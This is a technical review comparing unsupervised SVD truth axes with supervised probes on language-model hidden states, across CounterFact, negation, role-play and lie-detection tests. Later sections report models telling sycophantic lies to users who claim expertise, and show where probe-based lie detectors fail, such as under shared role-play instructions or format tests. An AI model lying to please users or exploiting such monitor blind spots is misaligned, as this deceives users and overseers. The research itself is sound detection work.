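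A supervised probe can give a large weight to a feature that tracks truth only in the training dataset, even if that feature barely changes the hidden state. For example, suppose the truth coordinate averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while an unrelated feature averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean difference is proportional to (1, 0.05), so the feature gets little weight. Linear discriminant analysis divides each entry by that coordinate's variance, which gives a probe direction of (1, 20). On statements like those in the training data, the probe's AUC is 0.977, compared with 0.922 for the mean difference. If the feature's relation to truth reverses in new data, the probe's AUC falls to 0.5, while the mean difference's is 0.921.

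Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature that could reverse in this way. Beijing is closely associated with China, so the feature tracks truth in "The city of Beijing is in China" but not in "The city of Beijing is not in China". Adding negated statements about cities to the training data made their probes generalise better, mostly to negated translations. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also helped, even though most of the test statements were not about numbers.

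## The SVD axis and supervised probes measured on the same activations

A probe can outperform the SVD axis even if truth has only one dimension. To measure the difference in real models, Vicidomini fitted the axis and his penalised logistic probe to the same hidden states and tested both on the same five folds of pairs.

This design favors the axis, because Vicidomini reads the states at the layer where the axis has its highest AUC, and the probe may do better at another layer. A concept's direction can change a lot between layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed mean differences for 17 concepts in 29 models. The directions at the first and last layers of the range in which a model builds up a concept had an average cosine of only 0.285.

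The design may also help the probe. The folds keep each pair together, but the same answer can appear in both training and test pairs. If "French" is the true answer more often than the false one, the probe can learn this from the labels and use it on the test pairs.

### Three sets of statements

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini reports these AUCs at layer 16. The last column is the probe's AUC minus that of the SVD axis.

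| Statements | Pairs | SVD axis | First two singular vectors | Probe | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

On known facts, the SVD axis has an AUC of 0.938, which is high for a method without a classifier. It still gets 6.2% of the true–false comparisons wrong, while a trained probe gets only 1.1% wrong, so the probe removes more than four fifths of the errors. On CounterFact, the probe removes less than a third, reducing the error rate from 20.8% to 14.6%. Vicidomini writes that the axis rivals a trained probe on known facts, but the gap in AUC looks smaller there than it is because AUCs near 1 leave little room for improvement.

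On the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the probe does almost as well as on CounterFact alone, while the axis does much worse. Vicidomini attributes this to the truth direction varying with the material. He also says the gap between the probe and the axis is far larger than either dataset alone would suggest, but he gives no probe result for TruthfulQA alone. If the probe already outperforms the axis by 0.2 on TruthfulQA, mixing the datasets explains little of the gap.

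A difference in sentence format between the two datasets could also widen the gap. It can lower the axis's AUC by shifting one dataset's scores, but a probe can cancel the shift by giving weight to features that distinguish the formats. Calculating the AUC separately for each dataset would remove this effect.

### Fourteen models

Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact comparison on 13 more models. In the next table, "Facts completed" is the number of correct completions out of 200 prompts, from which he calculates the know-rate. The last column gives results for an SVD axis fitted only to what the attention component in the same block adds to the state.

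| Model | Facts completed | SVD axis | Probe | Gap | SVD axis on attention output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 | 0.868 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 | 0.865 |
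| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 | 0.887 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 62 | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 | 0.849 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 | 0.895 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 | 0.898 |
| Granite-1B | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 | 0.821 |
| Granite-3B | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 | 0.822 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 | 0.674 |
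| Phi-2 | 75 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.065 | 0.822 |

The probe has the higher AUC in every model. The gap ranges from 0.007 to 0.150 and averages 0.079.

Vicidomini puts the standard error of a single AUC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs. The error of a gap should be smaller, because both AUCs come from the same pairs, but he did not estimate it. If the errors of the two AUCs had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap would be

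$$0.022 \times \sqrt{2\,(1 - 0.8)} \approx 0.014$$

The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, so this estimate is rough. It suggests that the gap in the instruction-tuned Gemma model could easily be zero, while most of the other gaps are clearly real.

A small gap between the probe and the axis can mean that both work poorly. In OLMo-2-1B, the gap is only 0.028 because neither method gets far above chance. The axis can also perform differently in models where the probe's AUC is the same. The probe reaches 0.831 in both TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have the same architecture and nearly the same size, but the axis reaches 0.748 in one and 0.690 in the other.

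### Does the gap shrink as a model knows more?

Vicidomini argues that the number of dimensions a model uses to represent a fact's truth depends on whether the model has learned that fact. The truth signal for a learned fact is concentrated along one direction, he claims, while any signal for an unlearned fact is spread over many, so a single axis captures less of it. He considers this his most novel contribution. If he is right, the probe should outperform the axis by less on facts the model has learned.

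Vicidomini compares the gap of 0.051 on the common facts with the gap of 0.062 on CounterFact. The difference of 0.011 is too small to mean much. Even if each gap had a standard error of only 0.014, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.020, and the error on the common facts must be larger because there are only 45 pairs. The two sets also differ in size and in the kinds of facts. Vicidomini checked the model's knowledge of the common facts informally, on a handful of prompts, so he has no know-rate to compare with CounterFact's 32%.

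The direction of the effect depends on how we measure it. The probe makes 82% fewer errors than the axis on the common facts and 30% fewer on CounterFact, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. We could instead measure the share of the probe's advantage over chance that the axis retains, (axis AUC − 0.5) / (probe AUC − 0.5). This share is 90% for the common facts and 82% for CounterFact, which fits the claim.

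Vicidomini also compares models. In an earlier version of the paper, he wrote that the gap tracks knowledge "every time". He later noticed that he had taken one model's result from the mixed dataset and the others' from CounterFact, so he remeasured them all the same way and withdrew the phrase. He now claims only that within each model family the gap falls as the know-rate rises, and that some families have larger gaps than others.

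His own figures contradict even this weaker claim:

- In Gemma, the base model has a know-rate of 36% and a gap of 0.098. The instruction-tuned version has a slightly lower know-rate, 34%, and a gap of only 0.007.
- In Granite, the know-rate rises from 26% to 34%, and the gap goes from 0.144 to 0.150.
- In the two smallest Qwen models, the know-rate rises from 28% to 32%, and the gap goes from 0.057 to 0.062.
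- TinyLlama, which Vicidomini groups with the Llama models, has a lower know-rate than either of them and a smaller gap.

The increases in Granite and Qwen are well within the margin of error, so they aren't evidence that the gap grows with knowledge. But the decreases that support the claim are also small. The gap falls by 0.023 from the smaller Llama-3.2 model to the larger one and by the same amount from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in each case only a little more than one standard error. The only large change within a family is in Gemma, where the two models completed almost the same number of facts (71 and 69).

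The Qwen models fit the claim better if we measure the share of the probe's advantage that the axis keeps, which rises from 78% in the smallest model to 87% in Qwen2.5-3B and 90% in its instruction-tuned version. This doesn't establish that knowledge causes the rise, because the larger Qwen models differ from the smaller ones in much more than the number of facts they can complete.

Across all 14 models, the know-rate correlates at 0.42 with both the axis's AUC and the probe's, and at −0.07 with the gap. Models that complete more facts may therefore give somewhat better results with both methods, which would leave the gap unchanged. However, 14 models are too few to rule out chance, and know-rates aren't strictly comparable across families.

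Instruction tuning may matter more. In Gemma, it raises the axis's AUC by 0.099 and the probe's by 0.008. In Qwen2.5-3B, it raises them by 0.013 and 0.001. The axis may gain more because tuning moves information that was already there closer to the top singular vector. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on two models and the effect in one of them is tiny.

Based on the supposed link with knowledge, Vicidomini suggests that the axis's AUC on a set of facts could measure how well the model knows them. He writes that the number of relations with an AUC above 0.6 ranks the models by how much they know, but this ranking doesn't match the know-rates. Llama-3.2-3B completed the most facts, 85, and 24 of its relations pass the threshold. The instruction-tuned Gemma model completed 69, and 29 of its relations pass. Phi-2 completed 75, and 19 pass.

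A better test would use a single model and dataset, so that the sentence format also stays constant. We could split the CounterFact pairs by whether the model completes the fact correctly, take the same number from each group, and compare the gaps. CounterFact is large enough to make the standard errors small.

### Is truth one-dimensional?

Vicidomini also claims that, on facts Qwen2.5-1.5B knows, a single direction carries the truth value and further dimensions add nothing. His main evidence is that adding the second singular vector doesn't raise the AUC on the common facts. The AUC falls slightly, which is unsurprising because the logistic regression that combines the two scores estimates its weights from 72 statements.

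This rules out a substantial truth signal in the second singular vector that the first one lacks, at least for affirmative statements at this layer. A later singular vector could still carry a useful signal. A probe can also use information that the two sentences of a pair share, such as a coordinate that tracks the topic. Subtracting the pair's hidden states removes that coordinate, so it can't appear in any singular vector with a non-zero singular value.

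The results for the second singular vector and the full probe are therefore compatible. The extra information the probe uses on the common facts lies mostly outside the plane of the first two singular vectors. We could locate it by adding the singular vectors to the regression one at a time. If the first five or ten closed the gap with the full probe, the pairs would differ in several ways that help to predict truth. If most of the gap remained after adding all of them, the probe would more likely be using information that the two sentences in a pair share.

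Vicidomini tried several other ways to improve on the single axis. He treated the scores along the first two singular vectors as a point in a plane and used its angle, which gave an AUC of 0.928 on the common facts. He also gave a classifier information from every layer instead of only the best one, which changed the AUC by −0.015, +0.015 or +0.019, depending on the version. He concludes that no alternative adds more than 0.02, but his table shows the angle reaching 0.676 on the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, compared with 0.638 for the axis. He doesn't discuss this exception, which may have more to do with sentence format than with truth.

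### A single axis on the attention output

The strongest evidence about the gap comes from an experiment Vicidomini ran to find out which component of the network produces the truth signal. He took the block where the SVD axis has its highest AUC and fitted separate axes to what the attention component and the feed-forward network add at the full stop. These axes are also top singular vectors of pair differences, and they need no more labels than the original.

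The attention axis outperforms the axis on the full hidden state in all 14 models, with an average AUC of 0.836 compared with 0.749. It also outperforms the probe on the full state in eight models, and its AUC is at most 0.018 lower in the other six. In Phi-2, its AUC is 0.822 and the probe's is 0.759. Vicidomini chose the block using the full-state results, so that choice did not favor the attention axis.

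This undermines his view that the gap is truth information a single axis cannot capture. In most of these models, one direction in the attention output ranks statements about as well as a probe with a thousand or more weights on the full state.

The full state also contains everything that earlier layers have added. Some of that material varies from statement to statement and adds noise to the scores, and some of it may make the top singular vector align less closely with truth. Consistent with this, an axis on the feed-forward output has a higher AUC than the one on the full state in 13 of the 14 models, though by only 0.001 in two of them.

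Vicidomini doesn't report a probe trained on the attention output, and such a probe might outperform the attention axis. Still, the attention output is worth trying first when using the SVD method on models like these, because it requires no extra labels and hardly any extra computation.

### What a mean difference would add

Vicidomini's comparison leaves out the mean difference. Unlike the SVD axis, a supervised probe uses the label of every pair and can adjust its direction to cancel unwanted variation. The mean difference uses the labels but makes no such adjustment, so its AUC would show how much of the gap between the probe and the SVD axis is due to the labels and how much is due to the adjustment.

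If the labels account for most of the gap, users of CounterFact should use the mean difference, since the dataset already provides labels. If the tilt accounts for most of it, they could try correcting the SVD axis with the covariance of unlabelled statements.

Burns and colleagues compared methods with and without labels, though they used yes/no pairs and centred the states. The two methods without labels were almost equally accurate on average across five models and ten datasets, with CCS at 71.2% and CRC-TPC at 69.2% (70.1% in another version of the paper).

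Labels still helped a good deal. Logistic regression on the same pairs was 83.7% accurate and beat CRC-TPC in all five models, by margins ranging from 9.6 percentage points in DeBERTa to 18.2 in GPT-J. Burns and colleagues treat logistic regression as a ceiling. They did not test the mean difference either, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from labels and how much from tilt.

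### Labels and tilt in the "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did include it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. EleutherAI used their benchmark to test VINC-S. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer "Bob" questions with systematic errors, then fitted directions to easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. The test measures whether a direction still tracks the right answer when the model's output doesn't.

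They report what share of the difference between a low and a high reference score each method recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{low}}}$$

The low reference is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and its average AUC against the correct answers is 0.53. The high reference is a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt, and its average AUC is 0.87. The next table gives the shares for methods that use contrast pairs. The first column of numbers averages over all models, and the other three are for Mistral-7B with different question wordings.

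| Method | All models | Mistral-7B, one template | Mistral-7B, mixed templates | Mistral-7B, mixed templates with a standard final question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The averages over all models correspond to AUCs of about 0.79 for logistic regression, 0.77 for the mean difference and 0.71 for CRC-TPC. The mean difference closes most of the gap between CRC-TPC and logistic regression, so labels contributed much more than the tilt. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the supervised methods weight the two states of a pair separately, while CRC-TPC uses only their difference. The pairs also end in opposite answers, so the result may not carry over to pairs with different content words.

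The gap between the two methods varies widely by task. CRC-TPC recovered more than logistic regression on addition (0.92 against 0.81) and subtraction (0.63 against 0.49). But it recovered only 0.38 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, where logistic regression reached 0.92. How much labels help therefore depends on how close the strongest difference is to the truth direction in each task.

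Mallen and colleagues also tested three supervised methods on single prompts instead of pairs. The mean difference recovered 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and linear discriminant analysis 0.60. Linear discriminant analysis applies the full correction for variation within the training data, so we would expect it to score lower if that variation changes between training and test.

When each question used one of ten or more templates at random, the share for CRC-TPC fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while logistic regression fell from 0.87 to 0.83. The tasks were the same and only the wording varied, so a difference in format can make the top component fail while a supervised probe continues to work. Vicidomini's gap of 0.203 on the mixed dataset could therefore arise even if the truth direction itself doesn't vary. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the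 share for CRC-TPC to 0.64. A fixed ending like this would be worth testing on the SVD axis too.

Label-free methods did worse in these experiments when they were fitted to questions nobody can answer, even though being able to learn from such questions is an obvious argument for using them. Fitting CRC-TPC to all the examples, including Bob's and the hard ones, lowered its average share from 0.54 to 0.36, and CCS's share fell to 0.15.

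One advantage of CRC-TPC and CCS was that their performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's questions. Supervised probes sometimes did well on Alice's questions but then reproduced Bob's errors, mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer matters more for supervised probes.

### More recent comparisons

Labels for an easier task cannot reliably replace labels for the task itself. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled number comparisons and tested it on harder material, alongside CCS and PCA of contrast-pair differences. One of their datasets contains statements by politicians and other public figures, each labelled for accuracy and, unrelatedly, for political leaning. Most of the methods tended to pick up political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

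Supervised probes don't always outperform the mean difference. *PoolBench* (2026) compares ways of finding directions for a range of general concepts. Logistic regression did at least as well as the mean difference on easy concepts but worse on hard ones, possibly because a probe with thousands of weights can easily overfit when the signal is weak. By model, it did better than the mean difference on Gemma, about the same on Llama and worse on Mistral. *PoolBench* doesn't test minimal pairs about facts, but its results are another reason to report the mean difference next to any logistic probe.

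Comparisons that include "PCA" need more care because the name often refers to a centred method. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes that researchers have often found that the mean difference recovers directions better than PCA, but the PCA it describes is centred. Im and Li may also have used centred PCA in their steering experiments. Neither result shows how the mean difference would compare with the uncentred SVD axis on Vicidomini's pairs.

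## Whether the direction represents truth

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's axis has an AUC of 0.79 on CounterFact pairs that it was not fitted to. This establishes that the direction separates true statements from false ones in that dataset, but not that it does so for other kinds of statement or that the model uses it to produce answers. A trained probe with the same AUC would have the same limits as evidence, because the score depends on the direction and not on how someone found it.

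Held-out statements and shuffled labels are enough to show that a direction separates true from false statements in one dataset. Ideally, we also check that the direction comes from what the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues checked this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitting four kinds of probe to its hidden states. The AUCs on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. To show that a direction tracks truth more generally, we need statements for which truth and whatever else the direction might be tracking give different labels. We also have to change a hidden state along the direction and measure the model's output if we want to show that the model uses it.

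### Truth against probability

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, but negation tends to reverse this. "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia" is false, yet a model may assign a higher probability to "Russia" as the ending than to "South Africa". A direction that tracks probability would therefore rank many false negated statements above true ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to detect language models' beliefs even if the models have them. One difficulty is that if several properties fit the labels equally well, the labelled statements can't determine which one a probe follows. Bao and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that their probes probably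 capture an overlap between objective facts and widely held beliefs.

However, they dispute that the probes cause the failure on negation, and attribute it to the models instead. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a small neural network and a mean-difference probe on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But any AUC above 0.5 counted as a success, so some of these directions could still separate true from false statements poorly.

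The choice of layer may account for part of this pattern. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 8 onwards. On negated statements, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, and probes started to rank these statements correctly only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction $t_G$ for about 9%. The two shares were equal at layer 12, and $t_G$ had the larger share by layer 16. Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter models at layer 12 or 13, close to this crossover.

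This matters for the SVD axis because a direction can have a high AUC on affirmative pairs and still reverse under negation at the same layer. Vicidomini ran his negation test at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which he chose using only affirmative statements. The reversal he found there is consistent with either a direction that tracks probability or a truth direction that depends on polarity. Repeating the test at later layers would show whether the reversal disappears in this model too.

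A test without negation separates truth from probability more directly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of easy questions with examples of wrong answers earning points under the scoring rule. The models then gave the false answer to the next question a higher probability than the true one in every test pair. The researchers measured whether probes still ranked the true answer higher.

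A logistic probe trained on affirmative and negated factual statements reached an AUC of 0.98 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.96 in Gemma 3 27B, so it was not simply tracking probability in those models. In Gemma 4 31B it reached only 0.59. The two high scores don't apply to Vicidomini's axis, because he fits it only to affirmative pairs and doesn't use the labels to find the line. Anyone with access to the hidden states could run the same test on an SVD axis, provided the model picks up the pattern of wrong answers.

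### Harder statements and different prompts

Bao and colleagues also tested whether directions fitted to simple statements work on other material. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions and on trivia. Wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference on the exam questions, which suggests the probes responded to the final answer rather than to the accuracy of the whole text.

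In a practical test, they sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that the support vector machine classified as true. This kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, which implies that it kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. The direction was therefore useful for filtering answers but far from reliable for judging individual ones.

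The probes also transferred to questions about a passage in the prompt and to summaries of news articles. In these tasks, an answer is correct if the text supports it, even if the text is inaccurate. The experiment didn't test passages that contradict the facts, so we can't tell whether the probes detect what is true or what the text supports.

Probes transfer poorly when judging a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Even probes trained on these statements had an AUC of only about 0.75, and most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. Probes trained on the two-city version scored about 0.6 on the five-city version, and probes trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three. The model had access to the same facts about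 cities throughout, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop on the longer lists.

Arithmetic truth also became readable in later layers than simple facts did. Vicidomini's proposed pairs, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", may therefore need a different layer from his factual pairs. If they failed at the layer used for the factual pairs, that would be weak evidence that the direction doesn't represent truth.

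The wording around a statement also affects how well a probe works. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, probes they had fitted to bare statements often did much worse, though for simple statements about cities, performance dropped in only a few layers. Fitting the probes to statements with the question included helped those trained on arithmetic, which then worked almost perfectly on simple facts.

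All of these probes used labels, and only one kind, the mean difference, is built much like an SVD axis. But many of the difficulties come from the hidden states rather than the fitting method. If a supervised probe can barely separate true from false counting statements, a method that uses fewer labels is unlikely to do better. Vicidomini's axis is safest to use on bare, simple statements like those he fitted it to.

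### Lies and the expectations of the user

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth has one direction or several. They trained logistic probes on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states for five kinds of statement (true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on one kind generally worked well on the other four.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, sycophantic lies, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. For the second, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then presented true and false statements. They counted the *true* statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods.

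On that second dataset, a direction that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUC of 0, and one that tracked what the user expects would have an AUC of 1. The actual AUC was 0.55, which fits neither. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one, so a shared direction exists. But this direction must respond to the user's expectations as well as to the facts, so it represents honesty in context rather than truth.

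An SVD axis fitted to the same mixture might differ. Literal truth would have a positive sign in most pair differences and a negative sign in those from the dishonest-person prompt. SVD squares the projections, so both groups would strengthen the same axis. The top singular vector could then follow literal truth and rank the second kind of lie backwards. Ying and colleagues did not test SVD. For this mixture, the better method depends on whether one wants to detect falsehoods or dishonesty.

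Training a model for chat may make its sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes fitted to the factual datasets detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

### Predicting transfer from two directions

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions using the Mahalanobis cosine,

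$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the test statements. Across pairs of datasets, it predicted the AUC of a probe trained on one and tested on the other with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

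In the earlier example with a suppressor variable, the SVD axis was (1, 0) and the best separating direction was (1, −6), because the second coordinate hardly varied. The ordinary cosine between them is 0.16, but the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.91 because the two directions give most statements similar scores.

The very high $R^2$ is less surprising given that a probe trained on the test domain itself had an AUC above 0.95 in every case. Any direction whose scores closely follow that probe's must also separate true statements from false ones well. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical account for later work. The measure doesn't replace a transfer test, because computing it requires a probe trained on the new domain, and the labels used to train that probe could be used to measure the AUC directly.

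It would still be a better way to compare SVD axes. Vicidomini compares his axes for different relations using ordinary cosines, which could be low even when two axes rank statements in nearly the same order. The low cosines that Poulis and colleagues found between probes for bare statements and probes for statements with a question could have the same explanation. The drop in AUC is better evidence that those directions differ.

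### Role-play and obedience

A model playing a flat-earther will make claims that it contradicts when answering as the default assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the default assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. Finding out what the character believes would require different labels.

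Most existing probes separated the two groups well, but they may have been detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character instruction. They also built datasets in which the true answer contradicts a character's private belief or breaks a formatting rule. In the formatting test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the only options are "(13)" and "[11]".

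The table gives AUCs for four of the directions in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the direction was fitted to | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | False answer more probable | False answer matches character's belief | False answer obeys format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True statements after "honest" and "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
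| One "yes" state minus one "no" state | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements in chat format, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second row is Zou and colleagues' reading vector, which is the closest in method to the SVD axis because it uses PCA of pair differences. It did much worse in Gemma 3 27B, where its AUC fell from 0.982 with separate instructions to 0.201 with the same instruction. But the two texts in each of its training pairs contain the same true statement and differ only in the instruction. Its failure is therefore good evidence that training on such pairs finds something close to obedience, but only weak evidence about minimal pairs of true and false sentences.

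The third row is only trivially an SVD axis, because the top singular vector of a one-row matrix is that row. It also provides little evidence about factual pairs, because it came from the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

Vicidomini's pairs most resemble the material in the first row, although the researchers in that row used a labelled logistic probe and added negated statements. Their probe had an AUC of 0.070 on the formatting test, so it nearly always ranked false answers that followed the instructions above true answers that didn't. Nothing in the construction of an SVD axis would prevent this failure, so using the axis to detect lies in conversations would be unsafe without a similar test.

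The first probe performed poorly under role-play partly because of which token's hidden state it used. Using the end-of-turn marker instead, which is the same token after every answer, raised the AUC under role-play from about 0.6 to 0.9. The full stop in Vicidomini's method serves a similar purpose.

The probe in the last row avoids the other failures because of its training data. The researchers added questions with an instruction to always answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse, and labelled the answers by their factual correctness. In these examples, the true answer violates the instruction and is improbable. The same idea could help SVD. Suppose an ordinary pair has the difference (2, 1), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is obedience. An axis fitted to such pairs is 27 degrees away from truth. Adding an equal number of pairs with the difference (2,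 −1), where the instruction requires a false answer, aligns the top singular vector exactly with truth. But if the obedience part were larger than the truth part, the top singular vector would align with obedience, just as it aligned with the larger difference in the earlier four-pair example.

A direction can pass the three special tests without representing truth. In Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" had an AUC of at least 0.99 on all three, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction, so its scores must have depended on some property other than truth.

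### True, false and neither

Using a single axis also assumes that truth and falsehood are opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 open models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* and concluded that the models do not encode the two symmetrically. They also found a separate signal for statements that a model has no basis for classifying as true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses invented names.

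An SVD axis can rank true statements above false ones even when truth and falsehood shift the hidden state asymmetrically. Suppose that, compared with a neutral statement at (0, 0), truth moves the hidden state to (2, 0) and falsehood moves it to (0, 1). The true state minus the false state is (2, −1). Along this direction, before scaling it to length one, the true statement scores 4, the neutral one 0 and the false one −1. The ranking is right, but a cut-off halfway between true and false, at 1.5, would classify the neutral statement as false, and a score on this axis cannot show that the model lacks an answer.

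Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. If the two probes' directions aren't opposite, that doesn't by itself show that the difference between true and false statements has more than one dimension, because each probe also has to exclude statements that are neither. For example, suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements with invented names, which are neither, at (0, 1). True and false statements then differ only along the first axis, but the directions that separate each from the rest with the widest margin are (1, −1) for true and (−1, −1) for false, which are perpendicular.

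### Whether the model uses the direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions represent truth by changing hidden states while the model was running. They gave LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and added a truth direction to the states at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They then measured how the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. The interventions could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. In the larger models, the mean-difference direction usually had a stronger effect than the direction found by logistic regression.

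This is evidence that those directions affect whether the model labels a statement true or false when prompted to do so. It doesn't prove that they represent truth rather than plausibility, because a model that labelled statements by plausibility would respond the same way. The result would apply to an SVD axis to the extent that the axis is close to the mean difference, which Vicidomini's comparison doesn't include.

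A direction that reads truth well may be a poor one for changing answers. Ying and colleagues separated directions that work across all their domains from directions that work in only one, then added each to the 8-billion-parameter Llama while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

On average, the domain-specific directions raised the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities by 0.05, which increased the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The effects were smallest when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so the directions mostly adjusted its confidence and did not reliably correct its mistakes. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones, and that only the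 domain-specific directions affect the output.

Vicidomini intervened on his own axis, but he measured something different. He had found that, just after the layer where the axis works best, the feed-forward network tends to add a component that moves true and false statements closer together along the axis. He split each feed-forward contribution $f$ into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it:

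$$f = (f \cdot v)\,v + f_{\perp}$$

In 18 tests on six models, he removed the part along the axis at one block, then measured the AUC at a later layer using the axis he had fitted before the intervention. The AUC rose in 17 of the 18 tests, by 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction instead changed the AUC by no more than 0.001.

This experiment measures how well a researcher can read truth from a later hidden state, not what the model answers. This measure could improve even if no later part of the network used the axis. The residual stream is a running sum, so removing a contribution along $v$ changes every later score by the same amount unless later layers react. Suppose true and false statements score 1 and −1 on average, and the feed-forward network adds −0.2 to the true ones and 0.2 to the false ones. Removing these additions widens the gap between the average scores from 1.6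 to 2 without any reaction from later layers.

The random control doesn't address this. A random direction in a space of about 2,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the axis, so removing the random direction could hardly change the scores. Removing another direction with high variance would be a stricter control. The reported p-value of 0.00007 also requires all 18 tests to be independent, but they come from only six models. If each model counted once, the smallest possible p-value from a one-sided sign test would be $1/2^6$, or about 0.016.

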